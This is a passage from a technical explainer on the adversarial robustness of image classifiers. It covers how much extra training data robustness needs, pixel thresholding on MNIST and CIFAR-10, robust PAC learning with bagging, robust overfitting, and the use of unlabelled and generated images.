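| 0.5 | 0.25 | 392 | about 50% | over 99.99% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 470 | 99.96% | over 99.99% | under 0.0001% |

The difference between the two linear columns shows the need for extra data. At ε = 0.4, averaging ten examples instead of using one reduces the linear classifier's robust error from nearly 100% to below 1%. At ε = 0.6, averaging does not help, because even the true θ fails on almost every image. The explicit constants in the proof of Theorem 9 are much too loose to show the need for extra data. At ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, they give a lower bound of 0.0001 examples, which any nonempty training set satisfies.

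A linear rule that uses only one of the 784 pixels does much better there. It is wrong on 25% of images, and perturbations with ε below 1 cannot increase that error. Rules like this prevent Schmidt and colleagues from proving that every linear classifier has a robust error near 100%. The one-pixel rule is still a poor classifier, and in the setting of the theorems its accuracy approaches that of a coin flip as d grows.

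Results on real digits are much like those in the linear columns. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell threes from sevens on MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified images and 99% under attack at ε = 0.25, which is 0.5 on the Bernoulli model's scale.

### Grey pixels

Thresholding works because no pixel values are near the cut-off. When a pixel is close to the cut-off, thresholding can enlarge the adversary's change. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and the adversary moves a pixel from 0.49 to 0.51, thresholding turns a change of 0.02 into a change from black to white. How well thresholding works therefore depends on how many pixels are within ε of the cut-off.

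On MNIST, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* that an adversary can push only about 47 of the 784 pixels across the threshold in the median image. This still allows about 2⁴⁷ different images after thresholding, and a robust network must classify all of them correctly.

Chen and colleagues put a threshold in front of networks that other researchers had already trained, and attacked the combination. An ordinary gradient attack would have been misleading because a threshold is flat almost everywhere. The gradient there is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even where adversarial examples exist, a problem called gradient masking. To avoid this, they computed the network's output with the true threshold and the gradient with a smooth curve of similar shape.

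| Dataset and training | ε, pixels 0 to 1 | Standard accuracy without → with threshold | Robust accuracy without → with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 99.2% → 98.8% | 0.0% → 75.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 98.4% → 98.2% | 92.7% → 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 95.0% → 38.3% | 4.2% → 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 87.3% → 74.6% | 45.5% → 34.3% |

On MNIST, thresholding, a fixed operation, raises an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from zero to 75% and barely reduces its standard accuracy. The 75% is an upper bound, since stronger attacks might lower it. For smaller changes, Chen and colleagues ran the network on every image that the threshold could output and proved that 96.4% of test images are safe at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, they could check only a few per cent of the images this way because the rest had too many possible outputs.

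On CIFAR-10, thresholding destroys much of the image. Retraining the ordinary network on thresholded images recovers a fair amount of accuracy. It reaches 80.4% standard accuracy, and 46.4% robust accuracy against an adversary with a quarter of the usual ε. The adversarially trained network, when retrained on thresholded images, has 38.3% robust accuracy at the usual ε, compared with 45.5% without a threshold.

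Using more than two levels would preserve more of the picture but add more cut-offs. If CIFAR-10's pixel values were spread evenly from 0 to 1, an adversary with ε = 8/255 could push about 6% of them across a cut-off with two levels, 44% with eight and 94% with sixteen. Chen and colleagues also let an algorithm choose up to 500 colours to suit the dataset, but this helped little. When they plotted the pixels by colour, they found no separate clusters that cut-offs could pass between. Adversarial training on images reduced to 50 colours still gave nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set but no more than 50% on the test set. Schmidt and colleagues also saw no significant difference when they tried threshold filters on CIFAR-10.

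Thresholding suits MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white, not because the images are small and greyscale. Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, has the same 28-by-28 greyscale format but more intermediate greys, and thresholding lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy on it from 71.5% to 66.5% at ε = 0.1. Chen and colleagues proved that rounding helps even when pixels are not exactly binary, provided they cluster tightly around a few widely separated colours and the network that receives the rounded image tolerates small errors in those colours.

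### Why a threshold gains nothing in the Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, every coordinate is continuous, with no gap between values where a threshold could go. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that, in this model, no classifier does better against an ℓ∞ adversary than the best linear one.

Bhagoji and colleagues' proof bounds the error from below and above. The adversary can again shift each Gaussian cloud towards the other. If the clouds have the same shape and the classes are equally common, the best boundary is a plane halfway between them, so no classifier can have a lower error than that plane against this attack. Bhagoji and colleagues then show that, for the most damaging shift, the linear classifier with this boundary does no worse against any other allowed attack. The same reasoning applies to a learner with few examples and a Gaussian prior on θ, who also faces two Gaussian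 clouds with opposite centres. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses a similar result for ℓ2 adversaries, where the best robust classifier is again linear.

The term "thresholding" can be confusing here. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses "soft-thresholding" to mean shrinking the class mean towards zero, which gives the best robust weights but doesn't change the pixels.

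Thresholding the pixels does harm in the earlier Gaussian example, where d = 3,072, σ = 3.72 and ε = 0.5. With θ known, the linear classifier's average score under attack was about 7.5 standard deviations above zero. Thresholding each coordinate at zero first reduces this to about 6, because it discards each value's distance from zero. With the signs of a single training example as the weights, the thresholded classifier has a robust error of over 99.9%, compared with 98% for the plain linear rule.

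## When the extra data cost shrinks or disappears

The Gaussian and Bernoulli theorems apply to two distributions that Schmidt and colleagues designed. Learning theorists often look for a stronger result, a number of training examples that is enough for any data distribution. By that measure, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than standard learning. This result is consistent with the Gaussian lower bound, although the two appear to conflict.

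### Guarantees for every distribution

The usual framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which starts from a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all networks with a certain architecture. For every distribution of examples and labels, the learner must use n random examples to produce, with high probability, a classifier whose error is within a small margin η of the lowest error in the class.

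The number of examples this takes depends on the VC dimension of the class, V, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, V is 3. Lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but every set of four points has at least one split that no line can make. With the corners of a square, for example, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. For linear classifiers on d numbers, V is d + 1. Ordinary learning takes on the order of V/η examples if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and V/η² otherwise.

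An ordinary learner can get close to these numbers by choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors. Adversarial training tries to do the robust equivalent, which is to choose the classifier that an adversary can make misclassify the fewest training examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this approach can fail however much data there is.

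Montasser and colleagues start with many points whose neighbourhoods (the sets of allowed changes) do not overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at a few isolated holes inside some of the neighbourhoods. No two classifiers share a hole, so V is at most 1. The data come only from neighbourhoods where one particular classifier has no holes, but a small training set is not enough to identify that classifier. For any number of examples m, there is a class of this kind on which every learner that must pick a member of the class has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine these classes, one for each m, into a single class with V still at most 1, for which no amount of data is enough for such a learner.

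An improper learner, which may output a classifier outside the class, can avoid this problem. In the construction for a single m, at most one classifier is wrong at any given point, so a majority vote among three different classifiers is right everywhere, although the vote lies outside the class. Montasser and colleagues showed that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever changes the adversary may make.

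However, their bound on the number of examples was high. Up to logarithmic factors, it was V·V*/η, where V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 when V = 10. For linear classifiers, V and V* are both about d, so the bound was of order d², while ordinary learning needs only order d.

### A vote among classifiers trained on random subsets

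Two papers removed the factor V* in 2026. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) did so in August, and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) followed in September with an independent proof. Both use bagging, an old technique that trains many classifiers on random selections of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

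Montasser draws each selection with replacement, so an example can occur in it more than once. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability 1/2, which leaves half the data on average, and call this binomial bagging. A robust learner picks a classifier from the class for each selection, as before, and the classifiers label every input by majority vote.

If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, both methods need on the order of V/η examples, the same as ordinary learning. Otherwise, Montasser's bound has an extra logarithmic factor, but Hanneke and Shaeiri still match the ordinary V/η² with a variant that learns the cut-off for the vote from held-out data.

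In their short proof for the perfectly robust case, they remove each example i in turn from n training examples, run binomial bagging on the others, and call example i hard if the vote goes wrong anywhere in the neighbourhood of xᵢ. The claim is that the number of hard examples, q, is at most 60V, no matter how large n is.

1. For each hard example, pick one point zᵢ in its neighbourhood where the vote is wrong. Half of the 2ⁿ possible subsets of the training set omit example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all the classifiers are wrong there.
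2. The average classifier is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q points. This is only possible if at least one classifier in sixteen is wrong at a fifth or more of them.
3. List, for each classifier, the points zᵢ that it gets wrong. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different lists when q is larger than V (e is 2.718…). With so few lists to go round, a large number of subsets must lead to one and the same list, with at least q/5 points on it.
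4. A classifier trained on example i is right everywhere in the neighbourhood of xᵢ, including at zᵢ. Every subset that leads to this list must therefore omit all the examples on it, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do.

Steps 3 and 4 are compatible only if

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^V.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the right side grows only as a power of q, so the inequality fails by q = 60V.

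A new test example can be treated like an example left out of the training set, so the expected robust error is at most about 60V/n. Reducing this bound to 1% requires n to be about 6,000V, or 18 million for linear classifiers on inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The 60 comes from generous rounding in the proof, and the important result for the theory is that the bound is proportional to V.

The proof follows a single point per example, which works because the vote makes the same mistakes whichever classifier we examine. Individual robustly trained classifiers may each misclassify some point near almost every example, but those points differ between classifiers. Montasser shows that at any one point in a typical neighbourhood, only a small fraction of the classifiers are wrong, so the others outvote them.

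Training 2ⁿ classifiers is infeasible, but a random sample of about V* subsets is enough, which moves the factor V* from the data to the computation. Montasser proved that, for some classes, any learner that runs robust training fewer than V* times can end up with a robust error above 20%, with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resembles the single classifier that fails in this theory because it was robust on nearly all its training images but fewer than half of the test images. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among several such networks would do better on real data.

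### How both theorems can hold

A guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest one. For linear classifiers, the hardest distributions already require on the order of d examples without an adversary, and an adversary raises that by at most a constant factor. The Gaussian model is much easier. Standard classification needs one example there, and robust classification needs about √d, which is still far below d.

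| Examples needed, for a fixed target error | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | 1 | about √d |
| Hardest distribution for linear classifiers | order d | order d |

Schmidt and colleagues compare the two entries in the top row, and Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the two in the bottom row. With d = 3,072, √d is about 55, so robustness could require much more data and still fall short of the worst case.

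CIFAR-10 is also a single distribution, and its images may well be far easier to classify than the worst case. The 2026 theorems therefore do not rule out that robustness on CIFAR-10 needs much more data than standard accuracy. They also give no useful bound for the networks people train on it. Large image networks can fit random labels on all 50,000 training images, which suggests a VC dimension V of at least 50,000, and a bound of 60V/n is then above 1.

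The result also depends on what counts as a robust error. In all the work above, a classifier fails on an image if its prediction for any allowed alteration differs from the original image's label. Another definition, "exact in the ball", compares the prediction with the true label of the altered image. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports that no guarantee can hold for every distribution under this definition, and gives a lower bound on the number of examples that grows exponentially with the adversary's budget. The learner has to know the correct labels even where training data may never occur. The two definitions agree in practice when the changes are too small to alter an image's true class, and the image experiments use the first.

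### More data and accuracy on unmodified images

Three papers from 2019 and 2020 study how more data affects the accuracy of robust models on unmodified inputs. The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues concern robust error, so these papers are not evidence against them.

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) measure how much worse an adversarially trained linear model does on unmodified data than an ordinary one. Their loss is the negative of the average score y(w·x), with every weight kept between −W and W. In a Gaussian model with a signal of μ in each coordinate, this gap keeps growing with more data if ε is above μ. If ε is below μ, the gap first grows and later shrinks to zero, and it grows for longer the closer ε is to μ. The Bernoulli model behaves similarly, apart from some oscillation, with its threshold at ε = 2τ, the limit found earlier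 for linear classifiers.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, measure the robust model's own loss on unmodified data, without the comparison. For the Gaussian model, they report that more data always lowers this loss when the adversary is weak and eventually raises it when the adversary is strong. At intermediate strengths, with ε somewhat below μ, they find that the loss falls, rises and then falls again (double descent).

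That double descent comes from a mistake in a formula that both papers use. With u for the average of the training examples multiplied by their labels, they give the robust weights as

$$w_j = W\,\mathrm{sign}\big(u_j - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j)\big),$$

which reverses the sign of a weight whenever |uⱼ| is below ε. But coordinate j contributes −wⱼuⱼ + ε|wⱼ| to the worst-case training loss, and when |uⱼ| is below ε this is smallest at wⱼ = 0. If uⱼ = 0.5, ε = 1 and W = 1, for example, a weight of 0 gives a loss of 0, while the formula's weight of −1 gives 1.5.

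In the results of Chen, Min and colleagues, the correction halves every gap but doesn't change the shape of the curves. In those of Min and colleagues, it removes the middle case, because more data now always lowers the loss when ε is below μ. The harm from a strong adversary remains. As it becomes clear from the data that the adversary can cancel the whole signal, the robust weights go to zero.

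Even when the gap in average score grows, the robust model does not necessarily make more mistakes. In the earlier Gaussian example with d = 3,072, the corrected weights and W = 1, the gap grows from about 6 after one example to about 250 after twenty. By then both models have average scores more than 11 standard deviations above zero, so both make almost no mistakes.

Min and colleagues also give an example that counts mistakes directly instead of using the formula. Each of N columns contains one point of class +1 at height μ and one of class −1 at height −μ, and the classifier can set its boundary at a different height in every column. In columns with no training data, the boundary stays at zero, which is correct. If ε is above 2μ, a training point of class +1 pushes the boundary in its column below −μ, so the other point in that column is misclassified. Every newly sampled column therefore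 adds a mistake. With ten columns, the standard error is 5% after one example and about 33% after ten, and it approaches 50%. An adversary this strong can move a point past an unmodified point of the opposite class, so the classifier cannot be robust on both. In a one-dimensional Gaussian simulation that also counted mistakes, Min and colleagues saw the error rise and then fall as training data was added, for ε between 0.7 and 1 times the signal, so more data can do some temporary harm at moderate strengths too.

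*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compares the standard test error of adversarial and ordinary training, both on real images and in a theoretical example. The example is a regression problem that has a perfectly accurate and robust solution. The true function is a staircase that is flat around each whole number, and nearly all the data lie exactly on the whole numbers.

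When the true function is a staircase, an ordinary learner with few examples fits a straight line, which is almost right. A robust learner has to fit a function that is level around every training point, so it fits the few steps in the training data and does badly on the others. Once the data cover all the steps, the robust learner catches up and then does better than the ordinary one. The training problem is convex, so the initial harm cannot come from the optimiser getting stuck in a poor local minimum. If the true function is flat instead, a simple function can also be robust, and adversarial training helps from the start.

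MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in the same way. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 with ε from 1/255 to 4/255, adversarial training raised the standard error, but by less as the subsets grew. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, it lowered the standard error, especially on small subsets. These results are consistent with a robust boundary being complicated on CIFAR-10 and simple on MNIST, though the experiment did not examine the boundaries. The CIFAR-10 trend suggests that enough data would close the gap in standard accuracy, but this is an extrapolation from experiments at half the usual ε or less.

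### Robustness to most changes

The amount of extra data needed can also shrink if the robustness requirement is weaker. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count a classifier as wrong on an image only if more than a fraction ρ of the allowed changes, drawn at random, fool it. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier has to withstand at least 99% of them.

They proved that for any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class of classifiers that needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples to learn with full robustness, but only a constant number, as in ordinary learning, if a fraction ρ₀ of failures is tolerated. The result applies to classes constructed for the proof, and the saving is modest unless ρ₀ is tiny, since log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 10 when ρ₀ is 1/1,000.

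The effect is larger in the Gaussian example, where the adversary could lower the one-example classifier's score by 4,723. If each coordinate instead changes by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 62. One example is then enough again, because the classifier fails the 99% standard on only about 0.011% of points, although its robust error is 98%.

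*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports that a training method built on this idea beat every method it was compared with on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points, when models were tested on withstanding 99% of the points in each ℓ∞ neighbourhood. That target is sensible for random noise or a faulty sensor, but it offers little protection against PGD, which searches for the rare changes that fall in the remaining 1%.

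## How robust accuracy changes with the amount of training data

None of these theorems settles whether 50,000 photographs are too few for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Experiments that vary the number of images generally support the idea that robustness takes more data. They also show that later training methods reached much higher robust accuracy than the 2017 method with the same 50,000 images.

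### Training on subsets

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains colour photographs of house-number digits. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, which allowed tests with larger training sets than the other two datasets could provide. The researchers drew the subsets at random but kept the classes balanced. Each larger subset contained all the smaller ones, so a difference between two sizes comes from the added images rather than from a different random draw.

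On each subset, they trained some networks with ordinary training and others against PGD at several radii. They then attacked every network with 20-step PGD at a range of test radii. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best accuracy over all training radii and network sizes, to learn about the dataset rather than one model. Ordinary training usually gave the best standard accuracy, and training at the largest radius gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test radius.

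On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the full training set was too small to show such a plateau. On MNIST, too, reaching a given robust accuracy required more images than reaching the same standard accuracy, although a thresholding layer reduced the number needed.

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) report robust accuracy for three training set sizes in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. They trained networks against PGD with ε = 8/255, about a tenth of the 0.3 usually used on MNIST, and tested them with 7-step PGD.

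| Labelled training images | MNIST: standard | MNIST: robust | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 60.6% | 30.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 37.5% |
| 50,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.4% | 50.0% |

On CIFAR-10, going from 10,000 to 50,000 images added 12.5 points of robust accuracy, or about 5.4 points per doubling, with no sign that the gains were about to stop. The standard accuracy of the same networks rose almost as much, by 11.6 points, so these figures don't show the pattern seen on SVHN, where standard accuracy levelled off first. On MNIST, 5,000 images were already enough to reach nearly all of the robust accuracy at this small radius.

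### What a learning curve can prove

Part of the subsampling result is true by definition. A classifier that is right on every allowed version of an image is also right on the original, so the best robust accuracy cannot exceed the best standard accuracy. Reaching 80% robust accuracy, for example, must take at least as many images as reaching 80% standard accuracy. Only the size of the difference and the shapes of the curves are evidence. SVHN is the most informative of the three datasets because there one can compare where the curves flatten as well as how high they are.

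The curves also give only an upper bound on the data requirement. If a network reaches 50% robust accuracy with 50,000 images, then 50,000 images are enough for 50%, at least under the attack used. They may also be enough for 60%, because another training method might do better with the same images. Unlike the Gaussian lower bound, which applies to every possible algorithm, an experiment tests only the methods that somebody ran. Schmidt and colleagues suggest only that CIFAR-10 may be too small for training a *standard convolutional network* robustly.

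### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust test accuracy throughout training. It rose to 56.8% soon after the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) was cut, which happened after 100 passes over the training set. Further training kept improving robust accuracy on the training images but lowered it on the test images to 48.6%.

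Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Large networks rarely behave this way in ordinary training, where test accuracy usually keeps improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly. In Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy fell towards the end of training while standard accuracy rose slowly.

The effect also occurs on SVHN and ImageNet. Robust test error on SVHN rose from 39.0% at its best to 45.6% at the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at ε = 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother error curves with the same rise. Larger networks did better both at their best point and at the end of training, but they also overfitted.

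The remedy is to stop training early. Using the test set to choose when to stop would bias the results, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. On a smaller network, this gave a robust accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of that at the best possible stopping time. Early stopping alone was enough to match TRADES, a 2019 training method that had looked like a substantial advance. With the same architecture and attack, plain adversarial training stopped at its best point had 42.3% robust error, compared with the 43.4% published for TRADES.

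These results make it hard to interpret the robust generalisation gap as a shortage of data. The 50-point gap in the first section came from a network trained until it fitted the training set. Training for too long lowered its robust test accuracy by about eight points, and stopping earlier would have given almost 57% with the same 50,000 images. The size of the gap depends on when training stops, so it can't be converted into a number of missing images.

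Still, overfitting is what we would expect with too little data. Rice and colleagues tried four other standard remedies: two penalties on large weights, blanking out patches of the images, and blending pairs of images. Without early stopping, none of them did better than early stopping alone. Only adding more images clearly helped when combined with early stopping. An extra 500,000 unlabelled images lowered the smaller network's best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%.

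A theoretical paper from 2026 derives a robust gap from overfitting itself. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a function that predicts a noisy number and changes by at most L per unit of distance. With σ² for the variance of the noise, R for the training loss (the mean squared error) and ρ for the adversary's ℓ2 radius, they prove that

$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

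No function can predict the noise in new examples, so the test loss is at least σ². A smooth function that has fitted the noise in its training examples has a low training loss, even under attack. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap between training and test loss under attack is at least 0.16. But this bound doesn't explain much about the CIFAR-10 results. Setting ρ to zero gives a larger lower bound, 0.21, on the gap in *standard* loss, yet on CIFAR-10 standard accuracy carried over to new images fairly well and robust accuracy did not.

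### Images without labels

Collecting more labelled images is expensive, but robustness may not need the labels. If a classifier fails robustly on an image, then either it mislabels the original or its answer changes somewhere within the allowed region. So

$$\Pr[\exists\, x' \in B(x) : f(x') \ne y] \;\le\; \Pr[f(x) \ne y] + \Pr[\exists\, x' \in B(x) : f(x') \ne f(x)].$$

The last term measures only how stable the classifier's answers are and does not involve the true label y, so it can be estimated and reduced with unlabelled images. It was also the larger of the two terms for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, which had a standard error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%. The network's answers must therefore have been unstable on at least 41.5% of test images.

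Three groups published versions of this argument in 2019: Carmon and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*. All three proved that in the Gaussian model one labelled example suffices given enough unlabelled ones. In the earlier example with 3,072 coordinates, the classifier trained on one example labels nine new unmodified points almost without mistakes. Averaging all ten points then cuts the robust error from 98% to about 0.02%.

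On real images, Carmon and colleagues used much the same procedure, which they call robust self-training.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Theirs was right on 96.0% of test images.
2. Collect 500,000 unlabelled images and let this classifier label them.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, taking half of every batch from each.

The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 was also drawn from. Most images in that collection don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore removed near-copies of test images, then used a separate classifier, trained with an eleventh class for "none of the ten", to select the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each class. The selection was far from perfect, and many images labeled "frog" or "deer" showed something else.

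The resulting network had 62.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, compared with 54.1% for the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 alone with early stopping. The extra images raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points, and the decline late in training disappeared. Longer training is an unlikely explanation, since the network took no more update steps than it would in 100 ordinary passes over CIFAR-10, though its batches were twice the usual size.

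Adding the same 500,000 images to *ordinary* training raised standard accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4% and left robust accuracy at zero. This is perhaps the closest CIFAR-10 result to the contrast in the Gaussian model. The comparison is a little unfair, because standard accuracy had only four points left to gain. The extra images removed 10% of the errors in the ordinary case and 18% in the robust one.

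SVHN allowed a cleaner test because its extra images have labels that an experimenter can hide. Carmon and colleagues trained on the 73,000 core images, then added the 531,000 extra images, first without their labels and then with them.

| SVHN training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
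| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The images were worth almost 11 points of robust accuracy, and their labels less than half a point.

Uesato and colleagues hid some of the labels in CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, the best existing method reached 32.5% robust accuracy. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with labels raised it to 55.5%. They also deliberately made the labels less accurate. Even when the classifier that labelled the added images was wrong on nearly half of them, the final network was 6.3 points more robust than one trained without those images. Wrong labels do little harm here because an image of a frog labelled "cat" still teaches the network to give the same answer when that image is changed slightly.

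Zhai and colleagues gained less from unlabelled data. Adding 40,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images to 10,000 labelled ones raised their robust accuracy from 37.5% to 42.5%, which is 40% of the gain they would have got if the added images had been labelled. Their method uses the network's own current answers as labels during training, whereas the other two groups got better results with labels fixed in advance by a good ordinary classifier. Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% with fixed labels but only 56.5% with a variant that did not use them.

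The extra images have to resemble the originals. When Carmon and colleagues replaced their selection with random pictures from the web collection, the gain was negligible, but with about 80% relevant images it was close to the full gain. Adding more images also has diminishing returns. Using 100,000 of the 500,000 new images gave about half the benefit. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a later study of the same approach, found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points.

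### More data or a bigger network

Record results on CIFAR-10 have usually come from using more data and a bigger network at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Uesato and colleagues published enough intermediate results to partly separate the two effects. They tested each network with a common 20-step attack and a stronger one called MultiTargeted. The first row is TRADES, trained without extra data.

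| Extra unlabelled images | Network depth | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34 | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 34 | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 34 | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 106 | 63.7% | 56.3% |

The measured effect of extra data depends on the attack and the baseline. Under the weaker attack, adding 200,000 images improves accuracy by 5.1 points, and tripling the depth adds 1.5. Under the stronger attack, the images add only 0.8 points and the depth almost 3. These gains from the images are measured against TRADES, which uses a different loss. Compared with the group's own rerun of plain adversarial training, which scored 47.1% under MultiTargeted, the same images come with a gain of more than 6 points.

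The drop at 500,000 images seems odd because Carmon and colleagues succeeded with the same number. Uesato and colleagues, whose filter had no "none of these" option, attribute the drop to irrelevant images. They also found that with the larger training sets, robust accuracy was low even on the training images. In 2017 the network had been large enough to fit the training data but failed to generalise. With several times as many images, the network was too small, which is why greater depth helped.

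*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compares many training set-ups and finds that the choice of loss function makes a considerable difference when there is no extra data. With extra data, the loss function matters less, network size matters more, and added computing power raises robust accuracy by a larger amount.

### Generated images and the current record

The web collection contained only roughly half a million suitable photographs. From 2021, researchers turned to image generators, which can produce unlimited new CIFAR-like pictures. The most successful are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Gowal and colleagues were among the first to use generated images in adversarial training, in 2021. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer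 and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69% robust accuracy by 2023 with the help of better generators. That figure, like the others in this part, is for ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses.

Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how data and network size trade off. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images each. Networks saw each image only once, with rare exceptions, so more training always meant more data. To the results they fitted a formula of the kind used for language models,

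$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E is what remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images match real ones.

With good images, the best way to use more computing power is to increase network size (N) and the number of training images (D) at about the same rate. With a hundred times as much computing power, both should be roughly ten times as large. With the worst generator, most of any extra computing power was better used to enlarge the network, because additional poor images improved it little. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports that image quality limits how much more data can help.

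According to the formula, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on correspondingly more images, using the same amount of computation. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. The gain is under one percentage point, but it is unusually good evidence that data mattered, because the network was smaller and the amount of computation had not increased.

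The network that topped RobustBench in April 2026, with 73.71% robust accuracy, was trained with a larger budget and one real image for every seven generated ones. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still lists it as the best result, so the CIFAR-10 record has barely moved since 2024.

*Lipschitz Thinking* also reports a measurement by Prach and Lampert on networks whose robustness can be proved. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, the share of images on which a proof rules out every adversarial example. That is close to the 5.4 points per doubling in the figures from Zhai and colleagues, but the two measures are different and the agreement may be a coincidence. Such gains cannot continue for long, because ten more doublings at five points each would take a network from 50% to 100%.

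According to the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting near that plateau would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the record network needed. Such a long extrapolation deserves some suspicion, but Bartoldson and colleagues found a plausible reason for a ceiling in the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, tried to label these images. By the study's criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the original class, and some of these clearly showed something else.

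If people would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but the result undermines the benchmark's assumption that changes of 8/255 are too small to alter what a picture shows. A strong enough attack can apparently alter it for about 7% of the test images. With those images removed, the record network scores 79.5%. No amount of training data could have taught it the "right" answers for the removed images.

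### Whether generated images add information

One objection to counting generated images as data is that they add no information if the generator learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Everything it produces is a function of those images and some random numbers, so a million generated frogs contain no information about real frogs beyond what the original 5,000 contained. If 50,000 images are too few for any algorithm, generating more of them should be useless.

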